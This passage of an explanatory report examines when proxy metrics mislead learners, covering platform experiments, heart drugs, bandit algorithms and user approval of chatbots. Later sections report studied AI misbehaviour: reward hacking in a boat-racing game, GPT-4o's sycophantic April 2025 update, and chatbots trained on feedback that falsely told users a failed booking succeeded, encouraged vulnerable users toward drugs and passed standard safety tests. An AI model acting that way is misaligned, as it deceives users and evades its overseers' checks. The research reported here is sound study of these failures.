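| Bing shows worse results | Visits per user up for 3 days | Visits per user down after about 2 weeks |

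In two of these cases, an early loss became a gain. A learner that relied on early activity would have removed Facebook's quality terms, but it would also have kept YouTube's tabloid videos and Facebook's extra notifications. Rejecting a good change does as much harm as accepting a bad one of the same size, but it is harder to notice. The early effects at Facebook and YouTube were small, so a company running thousands of experiments could easily overlook such a reversal.

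Bing's case is consistent with Microsoft finding no significant reversal, because the early rise in visits was never statistically significant. But an online learner that responds to small differences without waiting for significance could still have shifted users towards the worse algorithm during those three days.

Other signals at Bing were significant from the start. Users with worse results made over 2% more distinct searches per visit on the first day, because they had to rephrase their searches. A company that took more searching as a sign of engagement would have had strong evidence for the wrong decision. The share of successful searches, in which the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, fell immediately, correctly indicating that the results were worse.

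Song and colleagues then tried to predict whether each frequent user would visit more or less often in the following week. Predictions based on past visits alone were little better than guessing. A model with 60 features, including clicks and failed searches, was right 72% of the time. This suggests that an early measurement of an outcome isn't always the best proxy for its later value, although the evidence is about individual users and not about the effects of different algorithms.

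### When the costs grow more slowly than the gains

Total revenue can also reverse without any of its components changing direction. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the music service Pandora randomly assigned listeners to different amounts of audio advertising and kept each assignment fixed for 21 months. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed data on almost 35 million listeners in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. By the final month, each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect on listening time was negative from the start but took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a month-long experiment would have found only about a third of it.

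Suppose a new advertising policy immediately raises revenue per hour of listening by 1.5%. This figure is invented because Pandora's agreement with the researchers kept them from discussing what the results meant for its policy. If listening falls by 0.7% in the first month, total revenue rises by about 0.8%. Once the fall in listening reaches 2.1%, total revenue is about 0.6% lower than before the change. A learner that used the first month's revenue as its proxy would choose the new policy, even though it eventually lowers revenue.

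Subscriptions could make the early results look even better. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* covers a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect of advertising on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took over a year.

Pandora's data also produced estimates with the wrong sign, but for a different reason. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of advertising without the random assignment. They used only the 18 million people in the control group, who heard different numbers of ads for ordinary commercial reasons. These data suggested that more advertising reduced paid subscriptions. In the experiment, however, each additional ad per hour increased the share of listeners who subscribed by 0.14 percentage points.

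For listening time, the ordinary data gave the right sign but exaggerated the effect:

| Method | Estimated effect of one more advertisement per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison | −3.5% |
| Adjusted for past behaviour, age and location | −6.3% |
| Using regional and age differences in advertisers' demand | −11.5% |

One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advertisement. Heavy listeners use up the available advertisements and then hear fewer per hour, so fewer advertisements appear to cause more listening. More careful adjustment made the error worse. A surrogate index trained on ordinary records can have the same kind of confounding, and waiting longer for outcomes would not remove it.

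### Drugs that improve the surrogate

The heart drugs that illustrated the surrogate paradox show how much harm a reversal can do. Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) started enrolling patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave patients a drug openly, and only those who responded entered the double-blind trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore tested the drugs only on patients in whom they had improved the proxy.

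The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the deaths after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

There was about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 people in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were meant to prevent.

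Unlike CAST, the US Food and Drug Administration's *accelerated approval* programme, introduced in 1992, provides evidence of how often surrogates fail. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, on condition that the manufacturer later confirms the benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined the 46 cancer drugs that received such approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, 19 had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and 7 had no results yet.

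Nearly half of the drugs with results therefore failed to show a benefit that patients would notice. That is a much higher failure rate than the platforms report, but it counts a different kind of failure. These drugs didn't necessarily do harm, and the figures don't show how many did. They do show that a real improvement in a surrogate often brings no measurable benefit, even when experts judged the surrogate likely to predict one.

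Drugs still without confirmatory trial results may well turn out worse than the others. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 approved uses of cancer drugs, found that the most beneficial ones tended to get regular approval soonest, so an early count of confirmed drugs would be too optimistic. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trials.

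Regular approval does not prove that a drug has a clinical benefit. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that 63% of 46 drugs gained regular approval, while 43% showed a clinical benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval again relied on surrogates. Using regular approval to validate the original surrogate would therefore often mean checking one proxy against another.

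### Why companies may miss reversals

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. The way companies usually test changes partly explains this. If a change looks bad after two weeks, the company usually drops it and never learns whether it would have recovered, as YouTube's did. If the change looks good, the company gives it to everyone, so it has no comparison group for detecting a later loss. Facebook discovered the long-term value of its quality terms because it kept a group of users without them for two years.

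Long-running experiments are not typical. Companies tend to end ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, and to reserve long comparisons for their most important changes. They are especially quick to stop obviously bad treatments, so they have more evidence about whether early gains last than about whether early losses do. Staff may also keep an experiment going because they know something that the early metrics don't capture. People are also more likely to write about a surprising reversal than about an effect that stays the same. These biases work in different directions, and nobody has good enough data to say which is larger.

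Averages can also hide reversals. Amudala points out that more watch time may predict that new users will stay but that heavy users are getting tired of the service. In Amudala's simulated experiments on a video service, the proxy moved in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect in 68% of the checks on separate groups of users. These checks did not use each group's own long-term effect, so the 68% is not a reversal rate, but it is a reason to examine groups separately before relying on a high rate of overall agreement.

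A low reversal rate in past experiments is also weak evidence about a learner that searches for ways to raise the proxy. People designed most of those experiments to improve the product, and only some of their ideas had a large effect on the proxy. A learner can try far more options and keep those that score highest on the proxy.

Short-term gains can rarely become long-term losses in ordinary testing, yet often do so when a learner selects only the changes that raise the proxy most. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes. For 980 of them, the effects on the proxy follow a normal distribution around zero, and any increase in the proxy is a real gain. The other 20, like clickbait, raise the proxy by three standard deviations on average, with the same spread, but harm the true outcome. Only about 4% of all the changes that raise the proxy are harmful. But if a learner adopts only changes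 that raise it by more than three standard deviations, about 10 of the roughly 11 it adopts will be harmful.

### Notifications timed for the seventh day

One participant in the workshop described how this could happen with notifications. A company finds that changes that raise activity on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. It then tries to raise day-7 activity directly by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

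Suppose 30% of users are normally active each day, and a notification brings in another 5% of users on the day it arrives. A notification on day 7 raises that day's activity to 35%. If past changes kept four-fifths of their day-7 effect until day 60, the company will predict 34% for day 60. But the last notification before then goes out on day 56, so by day 60 activity is back to 30%, or lower if the notifications have annoyed people.

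In the earlier experiments, activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 because both depended on how useful people found the service. The notifications raise measured activity without making the service more useful. Another notification goes out on day 63, so if the company checked its prediction that day instead, it would find activity at 35% and conclude that the proxy had worked.

A learner that tries different notification schedules and is rewarded for activity on day 7 will favour schedules that send a notification that day, even if nobody intended it to. Averaging activity over the whole week would cut the apparent gain from 5 percentage points to about 0.7, but the learner could then raise the average by sending notifications every day. Facebook's year-long experiment suggests that doing so could eventually reduce usage.

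## How many true outcomes a learner needs

The company that timed its notifications for day 7 could have recorded day-7 activity for years without learning that its service was no more useful than before. It needed either the true outcome or a correct assumption about how day-7 activity was linked to that outcome to find the mistake. The number of true outcomes a learner needs depends mainly on how much it can safely assume and how rare the outcome is.

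### Two worlds with the same proxy data

Imagine two versions of the course site that differ in only one number:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who open a course, old rule | 40% | 40% |
| Users who open a course, new rule | 60% | 60% |
| Users who finish, old rule | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Users who finish, new rule | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The new rule is better in world A and worse in world B, where it favours catchy titles. A learner trained only on openings gets the same data in both worlds. The site's old completion records don't help either, because the site collected them all under the old rule.

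A learner's choices depend only on its data and its own random draws. It will therefore give the new rule to the same average share of users, s, in both worlds. For every 1,000 users it loses

2(1 − s) completions in world A

2s completions in world B

These losses add up to 2, so the learner must lose at least one completion per 1,000 users in one of the worlds. With 365,000 users a year, that is at least 365 completions a year for as long as the site runs. Neither more openings nor a better algorithm would reduce this loss. Tossing a coin for each user gives the best guarantee.

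The methods in earlier sections avoid this problem by assuming world B is impossible or unlikely. Surrogacy rules it out, and the podcast recommender's prior makes it improbable if courses with high opening rates usually had high completion rates in the past. If the site doesn't want to rely on such an assumption, it has to observe completions under the new rule. About 9,300 of its users would be enough to tell the two worlds apart with a 5% chance of error either way. This is far fewer than the 51,000 per group in the earlier sample-size calculation because the site already knows the old rate and is considering only two possibilities, 0.4 points apart.

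### When any reward could be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the reward the learner sees may be *corrupt*, meaning that an error specific to that state has changed it. In one of their examples, a learner in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

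"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, no learner can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the largest regret possible. The proof pairs any world with a second one in which each true reward is subtracted from 1, so 0.8 becomes 0.2, and changes the corruption so that the learner sees the same rewards in both. Whatever the learner does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed total, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

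A learner can still fail when it knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues describe one that tries to infer the true rewards and knows that at most two states are corrupt. After exploring every state, it settles on the one that looks best. But it could have made the same observations in a world where that state is the worst and a state it rejected is the best. With 100 states, its average loss in such a world is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

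In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reward. The learner can correct the error if it also gets information about the state from elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a source known to be free of corruption or from more than 2c sources, of which at most c are corrupt. If up to three sources could be wrong, for example, seven are enough, because at least four will be right and will agree. Under either condition, the learner's regret per decision falls to zero over time.

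For the course site, the extra sources might be teachers who review each course without seeing its title. But the proof requires errors to depend on the source, not the course. If a course's polished first video misleads all seven teachers, their majority vote will be wrong.

A learner with no other sources can still limit its loss by *quantilising*, or choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the learner's average loss is at most about 0.06. This also assumes that states with high true rewards are common, so that a random choice among the apparently good states will probably pick one that is actually good.

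### Checking a few outcomes

Suppose the courses run on other companies' websites, and the site has to pay each time it wants to know whether a user finished. It can afford to check only some users. Lee and Kosorok study this problem and propose a method they call the *Audited Surrogate Bandit*. Each round has five steps:

1. The learner sees the user's profile and chooses an action.
2. It sees the proxy, which is free.
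3. It sets a probability q of observing the true outcome, which can depend on the proxy.
4. It makes a random draw and observes the outcome with probability q.
5. It updates its estimates of which policies are best.

The proxy arrives too late to change the action, but in time to help decide whether the outcome is worth paying for. For each user, the learner then calculates

Φ = h + (O/q) × (Y − h)

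where h is a prediction of the outcome from the profile, action and proxy, Y is the true outcome, and O is 1 if the learner observes it and 0 if not. For unobserved users, Φ is just the prediction. For observed users, the learner adds the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/q to make up for all the errors it didn't see.

Once the profile, action and proxy are known, the random draw in step 4 has nothing to do with the outcome. O equals 1 with probability q, so O/q averages 1, and therefore

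average of Φ = h + (average of Y − h) = average of Y

The estimate is unbiased even if h is badly wrong. Unlike with a surrogate index, a poor prediction only makes the estimate noisier.

### What the correction costs when outcomes are rare

The noise can be severe. Suppose the site predicts a completion rate of 0.012 for everybody, the prediction is right, and the site observes each outcome with probability 0.05:

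| What happens | Probability | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| The site doesn't observe the outcome | 95% | 0.012 |
| It observes that the user did not finish | 4.94% | −0.228 |
| It observes that the user finished | 0.06% | 19.772 |

These values average 0.012, as they should. If the true rate were 0.016 and the prediction stayed at 0.012, they would average 0.016. But the variance is

0.012 × 0.988 / 0.05 = 0.237

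compared with 0.0119 if the site observed everybody. The standard deviation is 0.49, about 40 times the rate the site is trying to estimate.

After 100,000 users, the site would have observed about 5,000 outcomes, including about 60 completions, and its estimate would have a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. A simple average of the 5,000 observed outcomes would have the same standard error. Correcting the prediction removes its bias, but the other 95,000 users don't make the estimate more precise, because the site made the same prediction for all of them.

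A proxy can help more by showing which outcomes are worth checking. The estimate is most precise when the probability of observing an outcome is proportional to the typical size of the error in predicting it from the proxy. Openings are a poor guide because outcomes are almost equally hard to predict for openers, 2% of whom finish, and for other users, 1% of whom finish. Using openings to decide whom to check would reduce the number of observations needed by only about 3%.

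Reaching the third lesson is a much better guide. In the earlier example, 14% of users got that far under the old rule. Of those users, 10% finished, and nobody else did. If the site checks only users who reach the third lesson, each observation is worth about seven times as much as one from a user chosen at random. With the same budget, it could check 36% of these users instead of 5% of all users.

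Skipping these checks would be risky if some people finished without the site recording their third lesson, because the site would never check them. Lee and Kosorok therefore set a minimum probability of observing the outcome wherever it could help the learner compare policies, and they raise that probability where the outcome matters more for the comparison. If every policy still under consideration would recommend the same course to a user, the site gains little by finding out whether that user finishes.

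In a test on data from a video app, the proxy was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the outcome was how much of the video they watched. Using the proxy to choose which outcomes to observe helped most when the learner could observe 4% to 8% of them. At 2%, the learner used over three-quarters of its allowed observations in an initial period when it observed every outcome, so it had few left to choose using the proxy.

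### How regret depends on the budget

For T decisions, K actions, N candidate policies and B observed outcomes, Lee and Kosorok prove that regret relative to the best candidate policy is at most of the order of

√(K T ln N) × (1 + √(T/B))

leaving out further logarithmic factors. With 100,000 decisions and 1,000 observed outcomes, √(T/B) is 10 and the last factor is 11. It would be 2 if the learner observed every outcome.

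They also prove that no learner can do much better in the worst case. For any T, K, N and B, there are situations in which every learner has a regret of at least

c × min(T, √(K T ln N / ln K) × √(T/B))

where c is a fixed constant. The two bounds depend on √(T/B) in the same way, so a cleverer use of the proxy can't remove this factor in general.

When B is much smaller than T, the upper bound is roughly T × √(K ln N / B), or √(K ln N / B) per decision. The per-decision bound doesn't depend on T, so a site that makes ten times as many decisions without observing more outcomes gets no better guarantee per decision. To halve the bound, it needs four times as many observed outcomes.

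The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. With two rules, two candidate policies and 1,000 observed outcomes, the bound is about 3.7 percentage points per decision, even ignoring the constants. The two rules at the course site differ by only 0.2 points, so a learner that always chose the worse one would still satisfy the bound. The site would need about 350,000 observed outcomes to bring the bound below 0.2 points. The bound is this loose partly because it covers any outcome between 0 and 1, including outcomes that vary much more than course completion, which occurs only 1.3% of the time.

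In favourable cases, a proxy can greatly reduce a learner's regret without showing which action is better. In an example from Lee and Kosorok, the proxy works like a warning light that comes on in one round out of 2,000, whatever the learner does. When the light is off, the outcome is always one half. When it is on, the outcome is 1 for the better of two actions and 0 for the other. A learner that sees the light before deciding whether to observe the outcome can save its observations for a round when the light is on. A single observation then identifies the better action, so the learner's expected regret is at most half a unit. A learner with 100,000 rounds and 1,000 observations that must make that decision before seeing the light can have an expected regret of at least 12.5 units.

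The analysis assumes that the learner gets the true outcome in the same round it requests it. At the course site, the learner would make another 182,000 decisions before a check on today's user gave a final answer. The correction would still be unbiased for the action that user received, but the regret bound does not cover losses during the wait. Progressive feedback, as in Spotify's recommender, could reduce those losses if early signals still predict the outcome in the same way.

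### Getting more from each true outcome

In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) use predictions to reduce the number of true outcomes a learner needs. They assume that a machine-learning model can predict the reward for each current user and for a large pool of earlier users. The predictions can be too high or too low by any amount and may not rank the actions correctly.

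For each action, the learner estimates the average reward as

average true reward − λ × (average prediction for its users − average prediction for the pool)

Suppose the model predicts that 1.5% of the users who got the new rule will finish, compared with 1.3% of the pool. This group probably contained more keen users than usual, so the learner lowers its estimate. If every prediction is one percentage point too high, the error cancels when the learner subtracts one figure from the other. The learner estimates λ from how closely predictions and rewards have moved together, and λ is close to zero if the predictions are useless.

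When the differences between actions are small, the main part of the regret is approximately

Σ 2σ²(1 − ρ²) ln T / Δ

with one term for each action that is not the best. Here Δ is how much worse the action is, σ² is the variance of its reward and ρ is the correlation between prediction and reward among people who received that action. Ji and colleagues prove that no learner that performs reasonably well in every situation can do better in the long run. Without predictions, the factor 1 − ρ² would be missing.

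This formula uses the unit-level correlation, which is enough because the learner decides which action is better from the true outcomes and uses the predictions only to remove differences between the groups of users. In one test, the learner had to choose the most accurate of three commercial language models, and the prediction was whether a free model answered the same questions correctly. The squared correlation was 0.15, and regret fell roughly in proportion. For video recommendations, the squared correlation was 0.07 and the benefit was correspondingly smaller.

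At the course site, the squared correlation between opening and finishing is at most about 0.02, so even in the best case this method would reduce the 51,000 users needed per group to about 50,000. Reaching the third lesson has a squared correlation of about 0.09 with finishing, so using it instead would reduce that number by about 9%. When the site used the same signal to choose whom to check, each observation was worth seven times as much.

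The method also requires that the pool resemble current users and that rewards arrive without delay. Its main proof assumes normally distributed rewards. Ji and colleagues extend the proof to other rewards if the learner gives each action to a large batch of people at a time. The batches have to be larger when outcomes are rare. By their condition, 1,000 rounds with a completion rate of 1.3% would require batches of nearly 200,000 users. Their simulations showed benefits with batches of 100, though not for an outcome this rare.

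### Correcting a systematic proxy

A proxy could save far more if its mistakes followed a simple pattern. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, consider a language model that learns to give medical advice from many judgements by student doctors and a few by an experienced doctor. They prove that the students' judgements can reduce the number needed from the expert under four conditions:

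- **Same groups.** The students give two patients the same advice exactly when the expert would also treat those two patients alike, though the advice itself may differ.
- **Same range of advice.** Anything the expert would recommend to some patient is something the students would recommend to someone.
- **Few dimensions.** A small number of quantities is enough to describe all the advice.
- **No sudden jumps.** If the students give two patients similar advice, the expert's advice to those two patients is also fairly similar.

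The students can be wrong about every patient and still meet these conditions. If they always blame stress for morning headaches that need a blood test, the model can learn from them to group these patients together, then learn from the expert what to tell that group. In training, the model therefore first learns the groups and the possible advice from the students, then uses the expert's judgements to learn a small correction that turns the students' advice into the expert's.

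The number of expert judgements needed in the proof grows roughly as (1/ε)^D, where ε is the allowed error and D is the number of dimensions. With an error of 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the number of judgements by about ten, ignoring constants. Without the students, D would be the number of dimensions needed to describe the patients' questions, which is much larger.

This comparison probably overstates how many expert labels are saved. Both figures are upper bounds, so learning from the expert alone might take fewer labels than its figure suggests, and the proof assumes the first stage worked perfectly. Zhu and colleagues also say ordinary crowd workers would probably not meet the conditions, since they may not know which symptoms matter.

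The course site would fail the first condition if it relied on openings alone, since good and bad courses can have the same opening rate. Even when all four conditions hold, the learner needs some expert judgements, because without them it would only learn to copy the students, even with unlimited student data.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Some true outcomes are rare failures that a learner needs to avoid. Suppose the course site worries that its new rule will occasionally send a beginner to a course that gives dangerous electrical advice. It checks n users at random and finds no such case. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

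p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a site checks n cases and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 cases with no failures. If it finds one failure, it needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

A thousand observed outcomes are far too few for this. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the site has a 90% chance of seeing no failures among 1,000 users, although it should expect about ten among 100,000. If it checks a random 5% of users, it has to serve 600,000 people to collect 30,000 clean cases. A proxy that reliably flags possible failures would let the site check far fewer users, but it would still need a random sample of unflagged users to find out how many failures the proxy misses.

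The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so a clean record applies only to the rule that produced it. If the learner changes its rule after 10,000 clean cases and again after 20,000, a site with 30,000 clean cases has only 10,000 for each rule. It can then conclude only that each rule's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

### Outcomes from an older policy

Delay makes this problem worse. If the course site updates its rule every week, a six-month outcome describes a rule that is 26 versions old. The site can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old cases that the new rule makes more common. If the chi-squared divergence between the rules is χ², then n old outcomes are worth roughly

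n / (1 + χ²)

new ones. For a rule that keeps only the top tenth of the courses, χ² is 9, so 51,000 old outcomes are worth about 5,100. For a rule that gives everybody a course that used to go to one visitor in 10,000, they are worth about five. Old outcomes are worth nothing for a course that the site never showed before.

Weighting cannot correct for changes in the users or the courses. Ji and colleagues note that people further back in a company's records typically differ from its current users, which is one reason they designed their method to work with a fairly small pool. Suppose completion rates fall by 0.05 points a month because the site is attracting less committed users. Outcomes from people who joined six months ago will then overstate the current rate by 0.3 points, however many outcomes the site collects. An equal fall under both rules doesn't affect the comparison between them,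 but the fall will be unequal if, for example, the newer users are more easily drawn in by catchy titles.

The site could keep giving one fixed version of its rule to a random 10% of users, so that the outcomes arriving six months later come from a rule still in use. At 100 users a day, enrolling 51,000 would take 510 days, and the last outcomes would arrive six months after that. A larger share would be faster but would leave more people with a rule that the learner may already have good reason to replace.

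## Whether user approval of language models tracks later benefit

The course site can look up who finished, but a chatbot's developer seldom learns what happened after the chatbot gave someone advice about a job or a marriage. The developer sees only the user's reaction at the time, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Developers use these reactions as proxies when they train language models and decide which version to release.

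### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Four days later, the company began withdrawing that version because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

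OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and one update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

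| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Experiment with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

The experiment measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the signal it had trained the model to improve. Like the company that timed its notifications for day 7, OpenAI could expect a good result whether or not the product had become more useful.

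OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over its testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". After monitoring the full release for two days, it changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the old version on Monday.

The episode is good evidence that user approval can favour behaviour the developer considers bad. It is weaker evidence about later harm, because the new version was available for less than a week and OpenAI reported no later outcomes for its users. User feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored after the release.

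In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In its second account, on 2 May, it said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction after six months would be better informed, but it would still be a form of approval.

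### Rating advice before and after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether people give better feedback once they know how the advice turned out. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The true outcome is

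- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if it does

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger language model played the customer and picked the conversation it preferred. In one version, it chose as soon as the conversations ended. In the other, which they call *hindsight simulation*, it chose after learning whether the product met the requirement.

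A chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average user satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true outcome was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on feedback given with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true outcome was +0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered the true outcome when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

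They then tried two of the chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True outcome | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with the true outcome for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). If each figure is based on 100 people, the correlations were about 0.34 and 0.07, so even with the better chatbot, an individual rating was only a rough guide to the true outcome.

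Hindsight helps because it removes a reason to mislead. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by recommending a better product or by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, the model that predicts the consequences is not given the conversation, so exaggeration cannot influence it. Its predictions can still be wrong. When a smaller, less accurate model simulated the consequences, the true outcome fell from 0.18 to 0.12. A learner might also find advice whose simulated results are better than its real ones, just as learners exploit errors in other reward models.

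The study's main limitation is that it simulates hindsight. Participants were given a requirement, made an imaginary purchase and learned one fact about it soon afterwards. This is a good test of what happens when customers can't check a claim, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could predict the state of someone's marriage a year after giving advice.

The simulation also has to reach far enough into the future. Suppose it covers N further steps, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues' bound then implies that a comparison of two policies can be wrong by at most a share

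γ^(N+1)

of the largest possible difference between them. If each month counts 0.9 times as much as the last, six months of hindsight could still leave an error of 48%. Two years would reduce it to about 7%.

### Harm to a small group of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would discover the problem only later. A chatbot can also harm a few users while its average rating improves, if it treats users differently from one another.

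In another setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or violence. Some were vulnerable and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Their descriptions hinted at which kind of user they were. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while continuing to treat everyone else appropriately.

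Suppose approval stays at 80% among ordinary users but rises from 40% to 90% among the 2% who are vulnerable. Overall approval then rises from 79.2% to 80.2%. A staff member who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user.

Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the test questions contained none of the hints that triggered the behaviour. The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set. This barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. When they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them.

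Williams and colleagues simulated their users and decided how those users would give ratings. The experiments therefore don't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. They do show that a model can learn to give such encouragement even if few users would reward it, as long as the model can tell who those users are.

### Ratings and regret in real conversations

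In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's or lead them to act against their own values. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that they regretted it.

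A second data set contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs of moral judgements or actions against the user's own values, often with regret | Well below average |

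The last row suggests that ratings reflect harm when users have noticed it. The row above it is more worrying because most people who had adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, showed no regret and kept believing them. If asked again six months later, they might give another thumbs-up, so even delayed approval can miss this kind of harm.

The study did not follow users over time, so it could detect regret only if they expressed it in the same conversation. It missed people who regretted something a month later and never told Claude. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People who ask a chatbot to judge their partner may rate answers more generously than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area.

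The harmful cases were rare. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about 270. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one conversation in every 5,000, those errors could account for the whole second group. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of human labels, but that standard is too loose to rule this out.

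Average approval is almost useless for detecting harm this rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and users give a thumbs-up to 85% of harmful conversations and 80% of the rest. If the company turned every harmful conversation into an ordinary one, average approval would fall by 0.005 percentage points. By the sample-size rule used for the course site, detecting that change would take about a billion rated conversations per group.

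Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which they call a *preference model*. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 answers and used the preference model to pick the best. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The preference model therefore seems to favor such answers less than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do, but selecting answers with it did not make them much rarer.

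### Trials that last for weeks

Only a few studies have randomly assigned people to chatbots and measured both their immediate reactions and a later outcome. The most relevant is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,364 people in the United States. Some had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group used no chatbot.

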